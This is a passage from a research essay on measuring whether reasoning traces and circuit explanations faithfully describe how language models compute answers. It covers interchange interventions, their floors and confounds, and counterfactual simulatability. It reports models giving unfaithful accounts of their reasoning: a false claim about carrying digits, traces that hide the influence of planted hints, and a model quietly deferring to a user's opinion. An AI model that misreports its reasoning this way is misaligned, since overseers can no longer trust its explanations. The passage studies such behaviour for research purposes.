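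One of their examples is a small circuit for the equality task that computes the answer directly from all four items. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses that record. We can work out whether the second pair matches by comparing the record with the answer, so we can redescribe the circuit as making two comparisons and then combining them. To set the first comparison to "match" in this description, we have to set the unused record and also rewire the part that computes the answer. The circuit formally implements the two-step algorithm, but few people would explain its success that way. The unused record resembles a reasoning trace that plays no part in producing the answer.

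Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she makes two comparisons and then combines them, she should also manage with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down one. If she instead uses a lookup table with entries only for shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

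They also point out that Sutter and colleagues had trouble learning the required maps, even with reversible networks. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first item, but the same kind of map fitted the two-comparison algorithm almost perfectly. So we can't rely on bad maps being hard to learn.

Their reply successfully defends the theory as an account of what implementation is, but they concede that if any map is allowed, a perfect IIA is almost no evidence of which algorithm explains the network's behaviour. The same problem affects the definition of faithfulness that Barez and colleagues use, which requires an explanation to describe a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. Without limits on the map, almost any trace with a working method would count as faithful to the hidden states of a model that gets the right answers.

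### Simple maps can also mislead

Several explanations can fit the same network even when complicated maps are banned. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

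Some of this is harmless, since a coarser algorithm that leaves out a variable can be as true as the full one. Real rivals, like A and B, are more worrying because a researcher who tests only one of them may find a match and stop looking. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least make an accidental match less likely.

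A linear map can also find a direction that controls the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). We can reconstruct it with three hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Value for input $x$ | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | $x$ | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | $x$ | 1 |

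The output is always $x$, and only the third neuron contributes to it. The first neuron varies but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. Swapping either one alone therefore leaves the output unchanged.

Now suppose the base input is 2 and the source input is 6, and we swap along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The base values are $(2, 0, 2)$. The swap adds 2 to each of the first two neurons, giving $(4, 2, 2)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 2 = 6$. Swapping the third neuron would have given the same output. The first neuron supplied the information about the source, and the second, which is inactive in every ordinary run, carried it to the output.

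The toy network shows that an interchange intervention can affect the output through a part of the network that never varies, if we swap along a direction that mixes this dormant part with an active one. In that case, interchange interventions lose one of their advantages over steering.

Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the direction into a part that cannot affect the output and a part that can, then swapping only the part that can. In the toy network, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect vanishes, showing that it was an illusion. If most of the effect remains, that is evidence the direction is genuine. They also suggest checking how much each part varies across ordinary inputs.

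Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how causality is defined. Their argument has some merit, because the swap in the toy network does change the output. If we want to know what *can* control the network, the direction is a correct answer. But a claim about faithfulness concerns what the network normally does, and the dormant neuron plays no part in that.

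The training objective adds another source of error. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that replacing only the learned directions often changes the output more than copying the entire state at the same place, which seems odd because the directions are only part of that state. On one benchmark, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole state.

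They measure the effect by the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. For small changes, the effect of the whole is the sum of the effects of its parts:

$$w^\top (h_s - h_b) = w^\top PP^\top (h_s - h_b) + w^\top (I - PP^\top)(h_s - h_b).$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, $w$ measures how sensitive the log odds are to each activation, and $P$ contains the learned directions. The first term on the right is the effect of the learned part, and the second is the effect of everything else. The effect of the learned part can be larger than the total effect only if everything else has an effect in the opposite direction.

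Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 higher on the source input than on the base input, and another's is 3 higher. Each unit of the first lowers the log odds by 2, and each unit of the second raises them by 1. Copying both neurons raises the log odds by $-2 + 3 = 1$, but copying the second alone raises them by 3. A training objective that rewards larger effects will select the second neuron alone, even if the network always uses the two together.

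In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, intervening on a direction learned by DAS at the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying that entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the DAS training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of replacing the whole input. Across 14 models, this brought the effect of the learned direction close to that target. The excess therefore came largely from how the direction was trained, not from the network.

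They recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside every learned effect. This comparison works best when the hypothesis predicts the source's own answer, as it does in their tasks. The whole state is not a suitable target in the raspberry example, because swapping the raspberry product should give 217, while copying the whole state before the output would give 160.

### Reading a trace after seeing the result

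A reader who interprets a written trace can have a similar freedom. Suppose a model writes, "6 * 20 = 120. Adding the rest gives 187." If we change the 120 to 150 and let the model continue, the reader has to decide what the new answer should be.

"The rest" could mean the 67 loose berries, in which case the answer should be 217. It could also mean all the berries that have not yet been counted. A model that thinks it has counted 150 would then add the remaining 37 and still reach 187. Both are reasonable readings of the sentence, but they correspond to different causal models:

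$$t = m + l \qquad \text{or} \qquad t = m + (c \times f + l - m) = c \times f + l.$$

Suppose we run 100 such tests, and the model gives the answer for the loose-berries reading in 60 and keeps its original answer in 40. The score is 60% if we commit to the first reading and 40% if we commit to the second. If we choose a reading for each trace after seeing the answer, the score is 100%, but we have only built a lookup table of the results and learned nothing about how the model uses its traces.

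The wording of a trace still limits how a reader can interpret it. If the model answers 283, neither reading fits, so the trace fails. An unrestricted alignment map could have fit 283 as easily as any other number. But longer traces allow more interpretations. Ten steps with two possible readings each allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different causal models, and even a reader who has to use the same model for every test could pick the best one after seeing the results.

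Researchers can also choose how to word the edit. They could keep rewording the sentence that says the clusters hold 150 berries until the model gave the predicted answer, much as they could train a direction to have the desired effect. In an extreme case, the new sentence could contain the predicted answer. Researchers can prevent both problems by copying the sentence from a source run or changing only the numeral.

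For the use claim, we can remove most of this freedom by writing down the whole mapping before the experiment, including how we will handle corrections. In the example, we would have to decide what "the rest" means or exclude the trace as too vague. Some choices remain, such as which problems to include, but other people can inspect them.

A researcher testing the report claim again has full freedom to choose the mapping, because they still have to search for the sites. Fixing the meaning of every word in advance doesn't remove this freedom, because the researcher can still choose how activations map to the quantities that the words name.

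Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Carrying the 1 is a correct way to add, so if the model satisfied the theorem's assumptions on addition problems, some map would make its false explanation pass every interchange intervention. An explanation we have good reason to reject could then get the same perfect score as a true one.

### What each remedy rules out

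Researchers have several ways to limit the map or to find out how much of a score comes from it. They rule out different errors:

| Remedy | What it rules out | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps | Most maps that could do the calculation themselves | Dormant pathways and exaggerated effects |
| Test on new kinds of input | Maps that memorized the training examples | Maps that learned the calculation |
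| Repeat the search on an untrained network | Scores that the map could achieve without anything the network learned | Maps that misuse information from training |
| Repeat the search for a scrambled variable | Scores that the map could achieve for an arbitrary variable | Rival algorithms that also follow a simple rule |
| Penalize complex maps | Large maps that add little accuracy | Simple maps that find the wrong thing |

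Researchers most often allow only linear maps, which can lead them to reject true explanations. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size, and no rotation can separate the two. They knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable in a non-linear form. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found is non-linear, but a linear map can still isolate the few dimensions that contain it. A low score with linear maps is therefore decent evidence against a hypothesis, but the network could still store the quantity in a form that linear maps can't isolate.

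How much we learn from held-out inputs depends on how different they are from the training inputs. In the IOI experiments, the problem appeared only when the names were new, not when just the sentences were. For the raspberry trace, we could train the map on bushes with up to 10 clusters and test it on larger ones. But a map that had learned to multiply would also pass this test, even if the network never multiplied. A failure would be hard to interpret too, since the network may use a different method for large numbers.

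Repeating the search on an untrained network helps detect maps that compute the answer themselves. If the same kind of map finds the product in a network with random weights, finding it in the trained network is not evidence that the network learned to compute it. By this test, the eight-layer map's result on the IOI task would provide no evidence of learning. But we can't simply subtract the untrained network's score from the trained network's score. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than before it, perhaps because training had made the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

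Comparing a trained network's score with an untrained network's doesn't show which of two rival algorithms the trained network runs. The trained network may hold the number of clusters, the fruit per cluster and the loose fruit in convenient forms that the untrained network lacks. A flexible map could use these to make a network that runs algorithm B look as if it runs algorithm A, and the untrained network would still score low.

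Scrambled controls come from earlier work on classifiers that read information from activations. Researchers worried that a powerful classifier might memorize the answers, so they also trained it on meaningless labels. Eftekharizadeh's test of explanations used the same idea, and directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of the effect. For the raspberry network, we could assign each question a product at random, train a new map, and measure its IIA.

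Random products may be too weak a control because they follow no rule. A map that had learned to multiply would score well on the real products and badly on the random ones. A better control would be a false algorithm that also follows a rule. We could train one map for algorithm A and another for algorithm B, with the same size and training, and test both on pairs of questions for which the algorithms predict different answers. If both maps score highly, the score isn't evidence for either algorithm.

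Penalizing complexity addresses the trade-off directly, but nobody has a principled way to set the penalty. For example, it is unclear whether an IIA of 99% with an eight-layer map is better than 90% with a linear one. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about classifiers and never settled it. Some measured how accuracy changed with complexity, and others looked for the shortest combined description of the classifier and its errors.

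Reporting the score for a range of maps avoids having to choose a penalty. The eight-layer map alone would not have shown that the largest Pythia model learned anything in training. Maps with one or two layers did show this, because they reached a perfect score only later in training.

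## What must be held equal before the two scores can be compared?

Suppose a model's reasoning traces have an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, and a circuit hypothesis about the same model has an IIA of 72%. This gap doesn't by itself show that the traces are the more faithful explanation, because IIA also depends on how often swaps at an inert site would match the predictions, how many variables the researcher swaps, how much they claim in their hypothesis, and which inputs they draw. Differences in any of these could produce an 18-point gap between two equally faithful explanations, or make a large difference in faithfulness look small.

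### Correcting for the floor

Wu, Geiger and colleagues found a gap of this size in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) between two hypotheses about Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and told the model to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly, so only swaps could distinguish them.

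To estimate a floor for each algorithm, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The floors differed because the algorithms don't predict a changed answer equally often. We can correct for this by rescaling:

$$\text{rescaled IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A site at the floor now scores 0, and a perfect one still scores 100%. These are the best scores for each algorithm, in per cent:

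| What the algorithm stores | IIA | Approximate floor | Rescaled IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 86 | 50 | 72 |
| The range as a single item | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| The midpoint of the range | 70 | 60 | 25 |

The gap between 90% and 72% grows from 18 points to 50. An IIA of 72% is weaker than it sounds because most of it comes from swaps that would also succeed with a random rotation.

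*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the same correction to compare tests of whether models agree with their own earlier answers. Chance agreement is 50% on a question with two options and 20% on one with five, so the correction changes an agreement rate of 60% to 20% on the two-option test and 50% on the five-option test.

A random rotation isn't quite an inert site, because it swaps a random part of the vector and may disturb the network. We can get the inert-site floor without intervening at all, by scoring the network's ordinary answers against the algorithm's predictions for the swaps. This also works when the network makes mistakes. Suppose the answer is yes or no, the algorithm predicts no change for 60% of swaps, and the network is right 85% of the time on every kind of question. An inert site matches when the network is right and the answer should stay the same, or when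 it is wrong and the answer should change:

$$0.85 \times 0.6 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 57\%.$$

We calculate the floor for a trace the same way, by leaving the text unedited and comparing the model's answer with the one the edit should have produced.

It is less clear where the top of the scale should be. If Alpaca gets 15% of questions wrong, even a correct hypothesis about how it succeeds should fail on some swaps. Wu and colleagues therefore shaded their charts from the 50% floor up to Alpaca's accuracy of 85%. On that scale, the lower-limit hypothesis would score $(90 - 50)/(85 - 50)$, or 114%, because swaps sometimes lead Alpaca to a right answer it would otherwise have missed. It seems better to keep 100% as the top and report the network's accuracy beside the score.

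Filtering questions by whether the model answers them correctly also changes IIA. For the hypothesis with both limits, the best IIA was 86% on the main test, 88% on questions Alpaca got right and 71% on questions it got wrong. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark discards questions the model gets wrong, so a circuit's score on it isn't comparable with a trace's score on unfiltered questions.

Rescaling stretches the error bars along with the score. The earlier interval of 4.3 points each way, from 1,000 pairs, becomes 8.6 points each way when the floor is 50% and 43 points when it is 90%. When the floor is near 90%, choosing more informative pairs will help more than rescaling.

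### Counting the variables

Traces usually include more quantities than circuit hypotheses do. A trace on a competition problem can have hundreds of steps, while most circuit hypotheses in the experiments above have one or two variables. Wu and colleagues found that fitting two variables at once lowered the scores slightly at several positions in the network, which may explain the drop from 90% to 86% in the table.

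How much the number of variables affects the score depends on how the researcher combines the tests. Suppose a circuit hypothesis has five variables, and swapping any one of them works 90% of the time. If the researcher tests each variable separately, the average score is 90%. If the researcher swaps all five at once, and the failures are independent, all five swaps work only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time.

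In a written trace, swapping everything at once can make the test easier. If we insert both a new product and a new total into the raspberry problem, the model only has to repeat the total, whether or not it would have used the product. Averaging over separate tests doesn't fully solve this. If edits to the product succeed 60% of the time and edits to the total always succeed, the average is 80%, and it would rise further if the trace restated the total before the answer.

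It is therefore fairest to compare the explanations one variable at a time. The raspberry trace and the raspberry circuit both include the product, so we can swap the product in the text and in the activations and compare the results. When the explanations share no variables, we can only compare overall scores, together with some measure of how much each explanation claims. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its addition involves carrying the 1, while the circuit hypothesis has variables for the sum's approximate size and last digit.

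### How much of the input does the hypothesis cover?

A hypothesis with no intermediate variables gets perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on any network that answers correctly, so a high score is impressive only if the hypothesis could easily have been wrong.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) measures one side of this trade-off, the strength of a hypothesis. It defines strength as the share of inputs that the hypothesis doesn't assign to the trivial model, which maps input directly to output.

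For their first task, Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which allows 1,000 different questions. Once it did this perfectly, they tested what each layer held. In the first four layers, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. By the end, only the full sum remained. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the trivial one was partly right, including the hypothesis that the network had already added the first two numbers. They concluded that a layer represents different quantities for different questions.

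They therefore let the hypothesis vary with the question. In one of their illustrations, the network adds the first two numbers first when the opening number is 3 or less, and adds the last two first when it is 4 to 6. For any other opening number, the trivial model applies. To find such groups in practice, they tested each hypothesis on every pair of questions, swapping in both directions. For each hypothesis, they then searched for the largest group of questions that kept the IIA within the group above a chosen threshold.

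A small example from their appendix shows the trade-off between IIA and coverage. One hypothesis has an IIA of 29% on all eight questions. Keeping only the five questions where it does best raises the IIA to 45% but reduces coverage from 100% to 62%. Neither pair of numbers describes the network better than the other, and quoting the 45% alone would be misleading.

The second task was to evaluate 64 true-or-false expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". With the threshold at 100%, single hypotheses covered at most half of the expressions. Combining two hypotheses raised this to 75% in one case and 88% in another. With the threshold at 80%, every hypothesis covered all of them. Combinations also covered more questions than single hypotheses on the addition task when the threshold was high.

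The floor makes the true-or-false results less impressive than they look. One hypothesis is that a site holds the first operand. In half of the expressions, the second operand settles the answer, since "anything and false" is false and "anything or true" is true. Swapping the first operand among these 32 expressions should never change the answer, so an inert site would score 100% on them. The single hypotheses covered no more expressions than this.

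A second inert site could cover 16 of the remaining 32 expressions, those that share one value of its variable, and bring the total to 75%. Assuming each hypothesis gets one group of expressions, only the 88% is higher than two inert sites could reach. Over all 64 expressions, an inert site for the first operand would score about 75%, so an IIA of 80% is only 20% after rescaling.

The addition task doesn't have this problem. Swapping the first number leaves the sum unchanged only when both questions start with the same number, so the floor is about 10%.

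Strength also measures only how many inputs a hypothesis covers, not how much it claims about each one. If one hypothesis is that a layer still holds the first number by itself and another is that it holds a partial sum, the two get the same strength when they cover the same number of inputs. The search also chooses the groups after seeing which swaps worked, so the groups need to be tested on new questions to find out whether each hypothesis still works.

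Coverage matters for traces because researchers usually test them on a much narrower range of problems than circuits. Each of Tan's causal models covered one word problem with different numbers, while a circuit hypothesis might cover all addition problems below 100. A researcher may also drop traces that backtrack or are too vague to turn into equations. If the remaining 40% of traces score 95%, that isn't better than a circuit's 85% on every question. We should either hold coverage equal when comparing scores or report both coverage and score for each explanation.

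### A hint that neither explanation mentions

Even when two explanations claim to cover the same range of questions, the sample used for each test can determine the result. Suppose some raspberry questions end with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a friend counted 300. On those questions, the model gives the hinted answer 65% of the time, whatever product we swap in. The rest of the time it multiplies and adds as usual. Neither the trace nor the circuit hypothesis mentions hints.

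On questions without hints, every swap has the predicted effect and both explanations score 100%. On questions with hints, both are right only 35% of the time. If half the base questions contain a hint, both score

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.35 = 67.5\%.$$

If one team tests the trace on ordinary word problems and another tests the circuit on the mixed set, the trace scores 100% and the circuit 67.5%, even though they describe the same steps and leave out the same cause. Rescaling doesn't remove the difference, because the floor is close to zero for both sets.

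If a share $h$ of base questions have hints, the score is $1 - 0.65h$. When one question in ten has a hint, the score is 93.5%, which many researchers would take as strong support for both explanations. The 65% is invented but realistic, since the cues in Eftekharizadeh's experiment moved some models' answers by similar amounts.

The example also shows why researchers comparing the two scores have to specify who may revise an explanation, and when. A researcher who sees the circuit fail on hinted questions can add a variable for the hint and test again, but the model's trace is already written. If the revised circuit then outscores the trace, the improvement came from a revision that was allowed only for the circuit.

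### A common protocol

To avoid these problems, a researcher could test both explanations as follows:

1. Write each explanation as a causal model, including what it predicts when the model corrects itself, and state which questions it covers.
2. Draw one set of base and source questions for both tests, with a stated share of hints and other likely influences.
3. Set the same variable to the same source value in both tests, and score the final answer by the same rule.
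4. Fix the reading of the trace, and the site and coordinates for the circuit, before scoring anything on these questions.
5. Put the same limits on the complexity of both maps, and run the same controls.
6. Report the IIA, floor, rescaled IIA, coverage and error bars for each explanation, with separate results for swaps that should change the answer and swaps that shouldn't.
7. Score the use claim and the report claim separately.

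Fixing the mapping in advance is already normal in part of the field. Entrants to the variable track of the competition that Arad and colleagues describe had to submit their site and map before the organisers ran the interventions. A similar competition for traces could require entrants to upload their equations and reading rules beforehand.

The error bars should cover repeated runs as well as the choice of questions. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that label traces as faithful or unfaithful. It altered traces in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing, and repeated the tests with different random seeds. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from the seeds. This is one preprint about detectors rather than IIA, but it is a good reason to distrust any comparison based on a single run.

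Averaging the scores for the use claim and the report claim would hide the difference between them. If a model always uses the product it writes but almost never computes that product in its hidden states before writing it, the scores might be 100% for use and 10% for report, which average to 55%.

Separating the claims also shows which comparisons can be made fair. The report claim and a circuit hypothesis both have their variables in the activations, so a researcher can test both with the same interventions, the same kind of map and the same controls. The use claim has its variables in the text, and some differences between its test and the circuit test remain whatever the researcher does.

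### Where the tests cannot be made equal

Changing a written number disturbs a model differently from changing an activation. If a question describes 6 clusters of 20, a written 150 contradicts it, and the whole network can detect the conflict. After an activation swap in the middle layers, only the later layers can. In Kang and colleagues' experiments on three-digit addition, changing a number in the text produced the predicted sum much less often than changing the activations at the same position in the middle layers.

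Both interventions target the same number in the same calculation, so the gap between the two results reflects how the model responds to the intervention. Labelling the results "faithfulness of the trace" and "faithfulness of the circuit" would make the circuit look much more faithful than the trace.

Control swaps, which take the product from a source bush that also has 120 berries in its clusters, can reveal part of the disturbance. If the answer changes in 10% of the text controls and 2% of the activation controls, the text swaps cause more damage unrelated to the product. The control is incomplete because copying only the number 120 leaves the text unchanged, while copying the whole calculation creates a different contradiction from the one a new product would create. Steps that the question doesn't determine, such as an arbitrary starting point, avoid the contradiction but are rare in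 arithmetic.

The limits on the maps can't be made strictly equal either. Reading "120" as 120 requires no training, while the rotation that Wu and colleagues learned for each site contained 16.8 million numbers. Banning trained maps would bias the comparison against the circuit, because its variables may not correspond to individual neurons. Allowing a trained map for the trace would be worse, since it could assign any meaning to the text.

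A more practical aim is to find out how well each map could score without a faithful explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated their search on an untrained network that could hardly do the task, the best site reached an IIA of 69%, about the same as the 66% from always giving the most common answer. When they applied the learned rotation to new instructions and inputs, the untrained network's IIA fell to 0%, while Alpaca's best score stayed within a few points of the original. A trace can be checked in a similar way by scoring it against a false reading, such as one that adds the loose fruit twice.

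These controls allow a rough comparison. If the use claim scores 30% and the circuit 90%, and the control swaps work equally well for both, the explanations probably differ in faithfulness, though the contradiction could still account for some of the gap. If the scores are 80% and 85%, there is no good reason to rank them.

### Predicting behaviour instead

The main alternative to causal abstraction is counterfactual simulatability, which tests whether a reader of an explanation can predict what the model will do on changed inputs. For the raspberry trace, we might show someone the text and ask what the model would answer for 5 clusters instead of 6. This test is much easier to apply to ordinary prose because nobody has to edit the trace, find a site in the network or draw a causal graph.

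In a large study of this kind, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two features. They made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

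$$\frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

This has the same form as rescaled IIA, except that the floor is the accuracy of a reader who hasn't seen the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they achieve 30% of the possible improvement.

The real scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information but left most of the readers' errors uncorrected. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women. Its stated principle was not to take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the genders were reversed.

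Comparing simulatability scores also requires holding equal who makes the predictions and how the changed questions are constructed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and language models, but that the measured benefit depended on both factors. Mayne and colleagues warn that a change can be too small to test how several features interact, or so large that the reader needs facts the explanation doesn't mention.

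### Training models to write predictable traces

Simulatability can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used it to make models admit when a hint had influenced them. The main version of their method works like this:

1. Add a cue to a question with two options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of them.
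2. Run the model on the question with the cue and without it.
3. Show a second language model, the simulator, the question with the cue, the trace and the answer, and have it predict the answer without the cue. It also makes a prediction without seeing the trace, as a baseline.
4. If the trace led to a wrong prediction, have the original model rewrite it to be open about the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts.
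5. Train the model towards traces that allowed correct predictions and away from those that didn't.

A trace counts as faithful here if it leads the simulator to the right prediction. It has to mention the cue when the cue changed the answer, but must not attribute the answer to the cue when the answer would have been the same without it. Hase and Potts take the geometric mean of the simulator's success in these two situations, so a simulator that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

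For cues, the training improved OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, where the model judges which statement follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of the answers that depended on a cue before training. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator's predictions without the trace barely changed, so the improvement came from the text of the traces.

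In one example, the user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning and reached the same answer, but did not write that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, the model wrote that the act would normally be judged unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view.

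A second version of the training used more general changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". This raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict without the trace. On the other two, the benefit of reading the trace grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.

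The gains were narrow in other ways too. For a large Qwen model, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on general changes, so a model can apparently learn to report one kind of influence without getting better at reporting others.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had more success with varied training data. Their system finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. For instance, a Gemma model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Models trained to predict the effects of such edits on their own behaviour also got better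 at predicting the effects of planted hints, which were not in their training data. These models were trained to answer yes-or-no questions about an edit, and results were mixed when the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations instead.

### What each criterion misses

Simulatability and interchange interventions disagree in predictable ways:

| Explanation | Can a reader predict the answers to changed questions? | Do swaps have the predicted effect? |
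|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A, for a network that runs algorithm B | Yes | No, if the pairs distinguish A from B |
| A correct trace that the model doesn't use | Yes | No, when the swap is in the text |
| Correct steps with no mention of hints | Not when a hint is added or removed | Yes without hints, often not with them |
| A correct claim that a site holds the number of clusters | No better than before | Yes |

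Algorithms A and B give the same total for every bush, so a reader who believes the network runs A will perfectly predict its answers even if it runs B. No set of changed questions can expose the mistake. The same applies to a trace that describes a correct method the model didn't use. This is a serious weakness if the reader wants to know how the model reached its answer.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic, as in the doughnut trace. That trace helped the simulator because one sentence described the model as deferring to the user. The model's answer might depend on that sentence, or the cue might have determined both the sentence and the answer. To find out, we could edit the sentence to describe the model as deciding to ignore the user, and see whether the answer changes.

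A predictive explanation also doesn't have to come from inspecting hidden states. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped readers more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, and inferred that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested this differently, by training two small models on the effects of prompt edits, both on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model's behaviour was as predictable for the other model as for itself. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other, but the second shows that learning about behaviour can be enough for good predictions. A high simulatability score therefore doesn't support the report claim.

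Simulatability is better than IIA at exposing omissions. In the hint example, a reader of the trace has no reason to expect the answer to change when we remove the friend's remark, but it changes 65% of the time. The failed prediction identifies the remark as the missing cause. A low IIA on hinted questions shows only that something is wrong, and the researcher has to compare questions with and without hints to find out what. Both tests miss the omission if none of the questions contain a hint.

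Simulatability also measures whether an explanation is useful to its reader, which IIA does not. A circuit hypothesis can pass every swap and still be too narrow to predict anything about the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model three tools that describe a network's activations, and none improved its predictions about prompt edits. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that changed the behaviour, one tool explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. These tools don't produce full circuit hypotheses, so the result doesn't show whether such hypotheses would help a predictor. Karvonen and colleagues had to forbid interventions, since intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was meant to predict.

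Mohammad and colleagues prove that no test based only on a model's responses to interventions can separate two mechanisms that respond identically. This limit applies to interchange interventions, so if A and B agreed on every swap a researcher could make, IIA could not tell them apart any more than simulatability can. Simulatability reaches the limit much sooner because it uses only changes to the input.

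The two criteria could also share an experiment. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's descriptions of its behaviour and of its internal mechanisms should both be consistent with what the model does across many inputs. One of their examples is a model describing how activation patching would change its output. We could give a reader the raspberry trace and ask them to predict the network's answer after a swap that sets the product to 150, with a misleading hint in some of the questions. A reader who predicts 217 every time would be wrong about a network that runs B and about one that follows the hint.
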